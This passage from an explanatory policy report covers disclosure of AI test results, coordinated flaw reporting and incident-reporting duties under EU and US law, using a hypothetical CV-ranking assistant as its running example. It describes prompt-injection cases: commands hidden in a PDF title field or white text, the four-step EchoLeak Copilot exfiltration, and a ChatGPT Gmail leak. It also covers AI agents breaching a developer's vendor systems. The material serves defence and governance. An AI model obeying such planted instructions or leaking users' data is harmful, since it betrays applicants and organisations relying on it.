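In the instructions, the company should list the 4 successes in 200 under cybersecurity and the career-break comparison under performance for particular groups. It should also include the title-field trick for as long as it works, because it knows that the trick lowers the protection an employer can expect. Giving only the 2% success rate would mislead the employer, even though the figure is accurate.

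The company can warn employers about the trick without explaining how it works. It could write: "Text that is not visible on the page can still raise a CV's rank. Check the skills of every shortlisted applicant against the visible CV." This tells recruiters what to check without telling applicants which field to use. Applicants can read the warning too, because providers must register hiring systems in an EU database that anyone can search, and the entry includes the instructions for use.

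Under Article 53, the provider of a rented model must give firms that build on it enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. The Act's minimum list for this documentation includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, architecture, maximum input size and the origin of its training data, but not evaluation results or attack success rates. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the models pose systemic risk.

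The Transparency chapter of the EU's Code of Practice provides a standard form for the documentation that Article 53 requires, and the form marks whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or customers. A provider that has signed the chapter must normally answer a customer's request within 14 days, including requests for further information the customer needs to comply. The recruitment company can therefore ask how often the model follows planted commands, but unless their contract covers that figure, the supplier may reply that it is a trade secret.

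### Authorities

The company gives its fullest account of its tests in the technical documentation that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. This file includes the test procedures, signed and dated test reports, and a description of the cybersecurity measures. Providers of hiring systems normally check their own compliance, so authorities read the file only if they request it. Authorities can also demand source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and other tests and audits have proved insufficient.

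The AI Office gets much more about the most capable models. A provider that has signed the Code's safety and security chapter must send it a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. Besides the justification for release and the random samples of inputs and outputs, the report must contain:

- all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, with an account of how testers ran and scored each evaluation
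- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's full abilities drawn out
- the safeguards and their known limitations
- the principles the model should follow, the topics on which it should refuse instructions, and its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation

An official can compare a provider's risk ratings with and without safeguards to see how much depends on the safeguards. If the provider rates the risk of cyberattacks as low with its filters on and very high with them off, the case for release depends almost entirely on the filters. The official should then examine the jailbreak results most closely.

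The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. A provider acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. It must send updates within five business days of approving them, and must normally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. Each update must include a changelog of how and why the report changed.

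Under California's SB 53, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), large developers need only send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how California is carrying out the law, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. A company's own summary is a weak basis for verification. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses those a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

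### Outside evaluators

Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 gives independent researchers a general right to examine a model or its test results. They see what the developer agrees to show them, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report. The main exception is that the AI Office can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf and can require the provider to give access.

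The Code makes voluntary arrangements more visible, at least to the regulator. The Model Report must describe the access and resources that outside evaluators had. It must also include their available reports, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and the evaluators keep control over publication. If no outside evaluators took part, the provider must justify their absence. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. Such a summary could disclose that a testing firm took part without disclosing what the developer let it see.

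The recruitment company should give the outside tester it hires almost the whole record, including the filter's rules and every attack that has worked. Otherwise the tester may spend a week rediscovering the title-field trick and have no time left to look for new attacks. The contract can let the company remove working attacks from anything the tester publishes, but it should not let the company change the tester's conclusions.

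### The public

Under the Code, providers publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary of a Model Report describes the assessment results and safeguards at a high level. A provider need not publish one if the model meets the Code's criteria for being similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. The European public may therefore see very little of the evidence that the AI Office receives.

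SB 53 relies much more on publication. Besides the safety framework, a developer must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer has to state basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of:

- their assessments of catastrophic risk under the framework
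- the results
- the involvement of outside evaluators
- other steps they took to follow the framework

A developer may put all of this in a system card. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of state laws by the think tank AEI, reports that Illinois has joined California and New York in legislating on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

An applicant cannot learn from these documents why the assistant ranked them low. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system seriously affects them. The employer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A recruiter could do this by naming the required skills that the CV did not show. Disclosing the full scoring instruction would add little for the applicant and would help CV-writing services tailor their clients' wording to it.

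### Legal grounds for withholding

*Senate Bill No. 53* lets developers redact the documents they publish when necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as they can without revealing what they are protecting, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

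A useful redaction note might read, "We removed two pages of prompts that get past our biology filter, because publishing them would endanger the public." The reader then knows that the filter has a weakness and that the developer has recorded it. A reader would learn almost nothing from "Redacted for security." The law does not list embarrassment as a ground for redaction, but developers can withhold a lot as trade secrets. For example, a developer might argue that its failure rates would help competitors. Outsiders can't judge that argument without the figures, but the five-year rule at least preserves the evidence for a later investigation.

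The Code lets providers remove details from public summaries to keep safeguards effective or to protect sensitive commercial information. Providers do not have to mark or explain each removal. This is easier to accept than it would be in California because the AI Office has the full version and can compare it with the public summary.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities and others who apply it to handle the information they receive in ways that protect trade secrets, source code, national security interests and the effectiveness of investigations. They may request only the data they strictly need, must secure it and must delete it once they no longer need it. A regulator's archive could contain the known weaknesses of dozens of products, so an attacker would gain more from breaking into it than from stealing one company's file.

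Article 78 requires authorities to protect the confidential information they receive, which makes their requests easier for providers to accept. It does not let a provider refuse a lawful request because the information is confidential. Authorities can still issue warnings. If the national authority learned that applicants were losing interviews because of planted commands, it could tell employers to check their shortlists without publishing the commands.

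### Does disclosure help attackers or defenders?

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist and cryptographer, wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtained everything except the key. This idea, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, makes sense because a key is quicker and easier to replace than a system that thousands of people use.

The recruiter's approval rule meets this standard, because knowing about it does not help an applicant get round it. The hidden-text filter does not, because someone who knows which fields it reads can put a command in another one. The company also cannot rely on keeping the filter's rules secret, as it could with a cryptographic key, because applicants learn something about them from every CV they submit.

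Secrecy can also hide weaknesses from the people who need to know about them. If the company says only that its filter is "industry-leading", an employer can't tell whether anyone has attacked it properly. Because the designers of 12 defences had published them, Nasr and colleagues could show how badly they failed against adaptive attacks, and other firms could then avoid relying on them. If the designers had kept the defences secret, customers might have kept trusting the original results, while patient attackers could still have found the flaws.

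In 2004 the American law professor Peter Swire proposed a model that treats both arguments as partly right. It compares how much a disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases. The examples here come from the recruitment assistant:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Publishing is harmless: the languages the assistant accepts | Publish: false alarms and fairness results |
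| Helps attackers a lot | Keep secret: a finished CV that beats the filter | Share with those who can act: the fact that the filter ignores the title field |

Swire also explains that a hidden defence, such as a covered pit, is most valuable against a first attack, when the intruder does not expect it. It loses value if attackers can try many times, learn from each attempt and share what they find. Defenders can regain some of the advantage by changing the defence between attacks.

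By these criteria, secrecy gives the recruitment company only temporary protection. Tricks spread quickly among applicants, and CV-writing services can learn from their clients' results. The company can change its filter in a day but can't change the rented model, so an attack on the model may keep working long after the company learns of it.

People who argue for publishing software flaws usually assume that the flaws will be fixed. For example, if an attack works because a filter doesn't check the title field, it will fail once the filter does. The company can then describe the attack publicly without increasing the number of successful attacks on its updated product.

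A flaw in a model often has no complete repair. Suppose 20 applicants know a phrase that the model obeys 30% of the time, and further training cuts this to 10%. If the phrase stays private, the training reduces the number of successful attacks from 6 a month to 2. If publication brings the number of applicants who use it to 100, the company should expect

100 × 10% = 10

successes a month, more than before the training. Publishing the phrase would leave applicants worse off than they were before the repair if it more than tripled the number of attackers. The phrase might also work on other firms' models, since many of the attacks that Dziemian and colleagues collected did.

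There is reason to withhold the exact phrase that makes a hiring assistant follow instructions in a CV, but not the weakness behind it. An employer that knows the model sometimes obeys text in CVs can ask a recruiter to check the shortlist, or can block the assistant from sending emails. These controls work without the exact phrase, and they protect against phrases nobody has found yet. Disclosure is therefore most useful when it describes the kind of attack, how often it works, what damage it can do and which control limits that damage.

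### Sorting the assistant's documents

The company can apply this reasoning to each document instead of marking the whole test record confidential:

| Document | What an attacker would gain | Who should receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted vacancies and file types, accuracy, false alarms, career-break results | Almost nothing | Everyone |
| The rule that a recruiter approves every rejection | Almost nothing, because software enforces it | Everyone |
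| Success rates for each type of attack | A hint about where to try | Employers in detail; the public in summary |
| The scoring instruction | Wording to imitate and details to use in a planted command | Evaluators and authorities in full; employers and applicants get the criteria in plain language |
| The filter's rules and the tricks it misses | A way past the filter | Evaluators; authorities on request; the model supplier where its model is at fault |
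| CVs that beat the filter | A finished attack | The testers and developers who need them; authorities on request, through a secure channel |
| Logs of real applications | Personal data | Staff with a defined need; authorities with a legal basis |

The company would probably most like to hide bad results in the first row. If the assistant often misreads two-column CVs or ranks disabled applicants too low, publishing this could cost the company sales but would not help anyone hack the assistant. Whoever decides what to withhold should therefore have to name the attack that each omission prevents or, if there is none, give another justification, such as privacy.

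Documents that are each harmless can reveal a secret when read together. Suppose the instructions warn about text not visible on the page, and a public table gives a 75% success rate for "PDF properties". An applicant could work out the title-field trick from the two in a few minutes. Before release, somebody should read all the public documents together, as an attacker would.

Summaries can also mislead. The two sets of tests together had 34 successes in 240 attempts, or about 14%, but one method worked 2% of the time and the other 75%. A range is more accurate, but attackers would learn from it that a very effective method exists. The company should repair the title field before it publishes the range, and give employers the warning in the meantime.

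### What developers publish in practice

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information about their leading models as of May 2025. The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies published much more about what their models could do than about risks and safeguards:

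| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Measures against theft of the model | 8 |
| Outside parties that evaluated risk | 5 |
| Results of risk tests from before release | 4 |
| Tests of how well safeguards work | 3 |
| A risk test that outsiders could reproduce | 1 |

The fall from 58 to 41 overstates the change in companies' behaviour. Of the 100 questions, 55 were new and only 9 stayed the same, and some of the revised questions were stricter. Seven companies prepared their own reports, compared with 14 the year before. But some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

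Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish capability results because these help sell the model, while risk results could expose them to lawsuits. The three highest scorers sell mainly to other businesses, whose buyers may ask harder questions than consumers. The evidence for this is weak because the study includes only four such companies, and the fourth, Amazon, scored 39. Even so, an employer has reason to ask for the assistant's test results before signing a contract.

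The index is also relevant to the argument that disclosure harms security. Eight companies described how they protect their models from theft, and Wan and colleagues think this level of detail does little or no harm to security. For example, a company can say that it limits staff access to a model and monitors downloads, without identifying the staff or the monitoring software. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, although both had cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

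Information about finished products is scarcer. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues looked for public information about 30 widely used AI agents in eight safety categories, such as risk evaluation and outside testing. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. The developers of 25 agents published no internal safety results, and the researchers could document outside testing for only three. Only four agents had safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the underlying model.

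Business agents had the largest share of empty entries, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products. An empty entry does not prove that the developer skipped the test. Vendors may share results with customers under confidentiality agreements, which might also explain why business products look worse here than in the model index. The researchers asked every company to correct its entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

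Neither index measures the effect of SB 53, because the agent index stopped collecting data on 31 December 2025, the day before the law took effect. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged it too early to assess in detail how the new transparency laws would affect companies' practices. Later work has examined the safety frameworks that these laws rely on.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks with the developers' own accounts of what had changed. Zhu traced 710 commitments and counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold or how binding it was. A developer would make what Zhu calls a partial announcement if it changed "we will test every model" to "we may test every model" and said only that it had "revised its testing commitments". Readers would learn that something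 had changed but not that the promise had become weaker.

Readers could not fully identify 64% of the material changes from the developers' accounts, which omitted 30% and only partially announced another 34%. Of all the changes Zhu traced, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. Developers did not fully explain 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. The exact percentages deserve some caution because AI models did most of the coding and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently.

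SB 53 requires a developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu points out that the justification may explain why the framework changed without listing what changed. A marked-up copy solves this with little effort. Anthropic has published one with every revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2, and in the revision that Zhu checked in full, the markings showed all five material changes. But Anthropic also withdrew three earlier versions of a separate compliance framework, so readers can't check its changelog against the old texts.

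Penalties may be too small to change what companies disclose. The EU and California both require developers to publish information about their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that a developer may rationally break such a rule if complying would expose it to copyright or privacy claims larger than the penalty. California's training-data law sets penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, whereas SB 53 allows up to $1 million.

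The larger penalty matters only if the state enforces the law. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control over a model, and did not do so. If the allegation is correct, OpenAI's legal problem arises partly from its own promise. A developer could avoid such problems by weakening its promises, and Zhu's results suggest that readers often couldn't detect the change from its announcements.

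## Flaws and incidents after release

The recruitment company finished its tests with some weaknesses unfixed, and people outside the company will find more. A flaw is a weakness or bad behaviour that someone can report even if it hasn't harmed anyone yet. An incident is an event that has already caused harm. For example, an applicant finds a flaw when they notice that a command in a PDF's title field raises a CV's ranking. It becomes an incident once other people lose interviews because of it. Custom and contracts mostly govern how outsiders report flaws, while statutes set deadlines for reporting incidents.

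### How coordinated disclosure works

Coordinated disclosure developed in software security. The finder of a flaw reports it privately and publishes it after an agreed time for repair. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software flaws, normally gives makers 90 days. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between finders and makers, allows 45 days by default. The delay lets the maker protect its customers before attackers learn of the flaw, and the deadline stops the maker from keeping the flaw secret. Many published flaws also get a number in CVE, a public catalogue, so that people know they are discussing the same flaw.

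This works well when the defect is definite, one maker can repair it, and the repair ends the danger. AI flaws often meet none of these conditions.

Many flaws are not software bugs. When the assistant marks down career breaks, its code runs exactly as the programmers wrote it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and found that they accept very different kinds of report. Google, for example, distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack, but its reward programme accepts only three and sends reports of harmful content elsewhere. A person who found the career-break penalty in a rented model would first have to work out whether any reporting system would accept it.

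Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks and found that flaws also carry over between models. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, so whoever finds a flaw has to contact each developer separately. Reporting one flaw to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI's security programme, CERT/CC and the research organisation MITRE would mean filling in about 45 required fields on five forms. Even then, developers might not be able to reproduce the fault. They need to know the model's version, its mode, how the user reached it and where the user was, but most forms have no fields for these details, only one for the model's name.

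Sometimes it is unclear who should fix a flaw. If an outsider reports the title-field trick, the company can make its filter read that field, the parser's maker can stop passing the field on, and the model supplier can train the model to obey such text less often. Each can reasonably argue that one of the others should act. More training may also only lower the success rate, so the attack could still work one time in ten on day 90. An agreed publication date helps much less in that case than when a patch is ready.

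### A common form for AI flaws

FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built in response, accepts every kind of flaw and incident. It begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material.

The first two answers determine which questions come next on the form. Someone reporting the title-field trick before anyone has used it would answer no and then yes, and the next questions would be about attackers. Someone reporting a career-break penalty that has kept people from getting interviews would answer yes and then no, and the next questions would be about the harm. If the user answers yes to the third question, the normal process stops and the form directs them to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending the evidence may itself be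 a crime. Few of the 12 existing systems included a warning about this.

FLARE-AI requires six fields and offers up to 30. The user can download the finished report or send it to several developers, agencies and databases at once, in a format their software can read. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations on the design, and several recipients have committed to connect to FLARE-AI. Majumdar and colleagues favour a similar arrangement in which coordination centres label each report and organisations subscribe to labels. Meta, for instance, could subscribe to the labels for its Llama models.

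Security researchers tried early versions of the form on flaws they had found before, which helped the designers remove confusing terms, but nobody has yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. Sending a report to more recipients increases the risk that the flaw leaks before it is repaired. FLARE-AI does not format reports for regulators, so a company that has used it may still have to file the statutory reports described below.

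### Legal protection for outside testers

Outside testers of a model usually need an account, and its terms often forbid the behaviour they want to test. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers had suspended researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal, and that some researchers chose less sensitive topics or shared findings only with close contacts. These observations come from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

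"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes two kinds of protection for researchers. With a legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows its disclosure policy. With a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend or restrict the researcher's account. The legal promise is less useful without the technical one, because researchers who lose access cannot continue their work even if nobody sues them.

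The main worry is that attackers will pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers could let universities or non-profits vet people in advance, or give suspended users a fair appeal. The legal protection would also cover only people who could later show that they had followed the rules, so an attacker would gain little by claiming it.

Developers have adopted parts of this. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that none of seven major developers offered comprehensive protection. But OpenAI had extended its safe harbour to research on "model issues" after seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal, and Anthropic had started paying for jailbreaks that work across many dangerous requests. Meta protected security research but kept "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which makes the protection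 hard to rely on.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs reward programmes for finding flaws, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over authorised research and to support the researcher if somebody else does. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a reward programme for safety and abuse problems that do not count as security vulnerabilities. This gives some flaws a reporting channel that they lacked when OpenAI paid only for security bugs.

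Company promises do not bind prosecutors, but the US Justice Department has said since 2022 that it will not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer warns that this policy does not necessarily cover all AI research. Someone who tests a hiring model for bias may not be looking for a security flaw, and so has less assurance against prosecution than someone who tests whether its data can be stolen.

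### What the EU's Code promises evaluators

The EU's Code of Practice goes further for the most capable models. For each systemic risk, providers that sign it must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to:

- the most capable version on the market
- the model's written reasoning, if available
- the version with the fewest safeguards against that risk

Providers must publish how they select evaluators and may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission. Models that count as similarly safe to a reference model under the Code are exempt.

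A provider must not retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing what they find. To keep this protection, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the model's availability without permission, unlawfully access confidential user data, create a significant risk to public safety, or use their findings to threaten anyone. If they come across user data, they must collect only what they need, not spread it, and delete it as soon as the law allows.

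They must also follow the provider's published disclosure procedure, which may not delay publication for more than 30 business days after the provider learns of the findings. This limit is about six weeks, roughly half of what Project Zero allows. A longer delay is allowed only if it is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase systemic risk.

The exception could matter for jailbreaks that training cannot fully stop, because a provider could cite the continuing danger each time the evaluator asks to publish.

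These rules protect only the evaluators a provider has selected. They do not cover a user who finds a flaw by chance, or the outside tester the recruitment company hires. The company can copy the terms into its contract and offer similar protection to anyone who reports a problem with the assistant.

### A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

CVE-2025-32711 went through the usual coordinated disclosure process. The Israeli firm Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an organisation's emails and documents. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study named after the attack, calls it the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection exploit in a production language-model system. Zero-click means the victim did not have to open or click anything.

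The attack worked like this:

1. The attacker sent an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for the assistant.
2. The victim later asked Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot followed the instructions and put confidential information into the address of an image.
4. The victim's software requested the image automatically, and the request carried the information to the attacker.

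Microsoft had safeguards at several of these points. Its injection filter missed the email because the instructions seemed to address a human reader. Its link filter missed a less common way of writing links, and its restriction on outside images allowed requests to a Microsoft service that would forward them.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers by May, so customers did not have to install anything. Aim Security published its findings in June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft knew of no attack on customers. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, but the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Only the higher score counts as "critical", so a customer that repairs critical flaws first could have given this one a different priority depending on which score it used.

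The repair blocked one form of an attack that had already worked on the same product. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, which a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. A phishing email made Copilot search the victim's inbox and hide the results in a link, which the victim then had to click. Within months of the July fix, Aim Security had found a version of the attack that needed no click.

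ChatGPT's research tool had a similar weakness when users connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email could make the tool send inbox data to an attacker's website. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's own security software might not have recorded it. The finder reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August and acknowledged the fix in September.

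All three repairs probably took longer than 30 business days. If the Code's limit had applied, the Copilot researchers could have published months before Microsoft finished, unless Microsoft had shown that exceptional circumstances required a longer delay. Copilot was also an easy case in one respect, because Microsoft ran the whole product. The recruitment company would have had to agree on the repair with its model supplier before anyone could promise a date.

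### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic ended up in a public dispute with Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former members of the US government's DOGE efficiency programme. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that Cathedral's AI agents entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours. Cathedral ran the agents under Anthropic's reward programme, which invited outsiders to look for flaws.

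*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Washington Post, gives a fuller account. It says that Cathedral reached Anthropic's meeting records, salaries, job offer details and internal chats about advanced models. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had spent days attacking Anthropic's own software without success before turning to other firms' business tools. It confirmed that the researchers had reached some customer contact and account details, but said they had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with its models.

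Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It turned off the affected software until the vendor confirmed a repair. It also informed federal officials and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

The two companies disagree about how the test was conducted and how much it matters. Cathedral sees the intrusion as a warning that ordinary business software can endanger even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it did. Cathedral says it accessed as little data as possible.

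According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's disclosure policy allows researchers to do only what is "minimally required" to show that a vulnerability exists, and asks them not to take data or publish without notice. A tester can prove that a vulnerability exposes data by viewing one record. Showing how much data is exposed requires more access, but a company is more likely to take a severe result seriously. Outsiders would need the logs of what Cathedral's agents opened to judge whether it went too far.

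Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Post. He considered the findings significant and thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, but said this problem is common. Even if Cathedral broke the rules, it may have found something Anthropic needed to fix.

Reward programmes should state whether testers may attack suppliers' software, because a company can give permission only for systems it controls. The recruitment company's policy could permit attacks on a test copy of the assistant, exclude the model supplier's servers, and tell testers to stop and report it if they reach a real applicant's record. The policy should also name a contact for testers who are unsure, because an AI agent can open thousands of files in the time it takes a person to reread the rules.

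### What counts as a serious incident

Under the AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The Commission issued draft guidance in September 2025. According to the law firm Hunton's summary, a malfunction can include misclassification, a sharp drop in accuracy, downtime or unexpected behaviour. For fundamental rights, the draft limits reporting to significant interference on a large scale. A parser error that scrambled one applicant's CV would probably not be reportable, but a hidden penalty on thousands of applicants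 with disabilities could be.

The California and New York laws have a much higher threshold. Under SB 53, a "critical safety incident" includes theft of model weights that results in injury or death, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that injures or kills someone, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls. On Anthropic's account, the Cathedral intrusion would not qualify, because nobody reached the weights or was hurt.

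Data protection and cybersecurity laws have their own rules on what must be reported. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers breaches of personal data. NIS2, the EU's directive on the security of important organisations, covers significant incidents at firms in listed sectors. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products, and its reporting rules take effect 15 months before its other main requirements.

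| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority where it happened | 2 August 2026 on paper; probably 2 December 2027 for hiring |
| Code, Commitment 9 | Serious incident in which a systemic-risk model was involved | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | August 2025, for signatories |
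| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | California's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
| GDPR | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours; people affected without undue delay if the risk is high | Data protection authority | 25 May 2018 |
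| NIS2 | Significant incident at a covered organisation | Warning in 24 hours; notification in 72; final report a month later | National incident response team or authority | October 2024, through national laws |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Actively exploited vulnerability, or severe incident affecting a product's security | Warning in 24 hours; notification in 72; final report 14 days after a fix for a vulnerability, or a month after notification for an incident | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 11 September 2026 |

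*Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as its start date, but the duty falls only on providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendments postponed the rules that make hiring software high-risk, so the natural reading is that its provider has no duty to report under Article 73 until 2 December 2027. If an authority reads the dates differently, a company that already has a reporting procedure in place loses little.

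The deadlines also start from different moments. Under Article 73, a provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. A deployer that notices a serious incident must tell the provider immediately. Under the Code, the deadline runs from when the provider learns that its model was involved, which may be weeks after the harm.

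Under most of these regimes, the first report can be incomplete. Providers that follow the Code must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. They must investigate the cause, including the inputs used and any safeguards that failed, and keep the documents for at least five years.

### A leak through a doctored CV

Suppose it is March 2028, when all the EU rules in the table apply to hiring systems. An employer licenses the assistant, which ranks CVs and then writes short feedback to each applicant. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, an applicant complains to the employer that the feedback contained someone else's phone number and salary. The employer tells the company immediately. By noon, the logs show that 12 messages contained details of 340 applicants.

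Nobody knows the cause yet. The assistant may have confused people with similar names. An applicant may have planted a command in a CV that made the assistant copy other records into the feedback. A researcher may have done the same thing to test it. The duties depend partly on which explanation is right:

| Rule | Confused records | Attacker's CV | Good-faith test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Report, unless risk is unlikely | Report, unless risk is unlikely | Report, unless risk is unlikely |
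| NIS2, if it covers the company | Report if significant | Report if significant, and say that malice is suspected | Report if significant |
| Cyber Resilience Act, if employers install the assistant | Report if severe | Report the exploited vulnerability | Report if severe |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Report if the breach of fundamental-rights law is serious enough | The same | The same |
| Code, for the model supplier | Only if its model contributed to serious harm | Possibly, within 5 or 15 days | Possibly, within 5 or 15 days |
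| SB 53 and RAISE | No report | No report | No report |

The GDPR applies whatever the cause, because strangers received personal data. The employer decides why and how to use the applicants' data, so it normally has to notify the authority, and the company has to help the employer. Counted cautiously from the complaint, the employer's deadline is nine o'clock on Thursday. If NIS2 also covers the company and the incident is significant, the company's first warning is due on Tuesday morning.

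The Cyber Resilience Act treats the same leak differently depending on the intent behind it. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. If an engineer finds a command in white text in one of the CVs on Wednesday afternoon, the company has evidence it lacked on Monday, and a new 24-hour reporting period may begin. If the applicant turns out to be a researcher, the rule on exploited vulnerabilities may not apply, but the leak could still be severe enough to report as an incident.

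The leak concerns data protection, a fundamental right in the EU, but the company must judge whether 340 people are enough to make it a serious incident under Article 73. If it decides that they are, it must report the leak within 15 days of Monday. The deadline is two days for a widespread infringement, which broadly means one that harms people's collective interests in several EU countries. The company could learn from the applicants' addresses on Wednesday that the shorter deadline applies and that its report was due that morning.

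The Act partly addresses such overlaps. If another EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on the provider of a listed high-risk system, Article 73 requires the provider to report only breaches of fundamental-rights law. A leak of applicants' data is such a breach, so the provider would still have to report it under Article 73. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Commission's draft guidance also covers how Article 73 interacts with other reporting duties.

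The model supplier may not know about the leak until the company calls. If the engineers conclude on Friday that the model followed the planted command, they should tell the supplier that day. A supplier that has signed the Code may have to treat the leak as a serious cybersecurity breach and report it within five days, or as an infringement of fundamental rights and report it within 15 days. It may also conclude that faulty access rules in one hiring product caused the leak and that it does not have to report it.

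The company should report the leak before it knows the cause, because finding the cause takes longer than the first deadlines allow. If it waited until Wednesday to call the leak an "attack" or a "bug", it would already have missed the earliest possible deadline. It can keep one dated record of what happened, who is affected, which data leaked, which version was running, and what it suspects but has not confirmed. It can base every report on that record and correct each report as it learns more.

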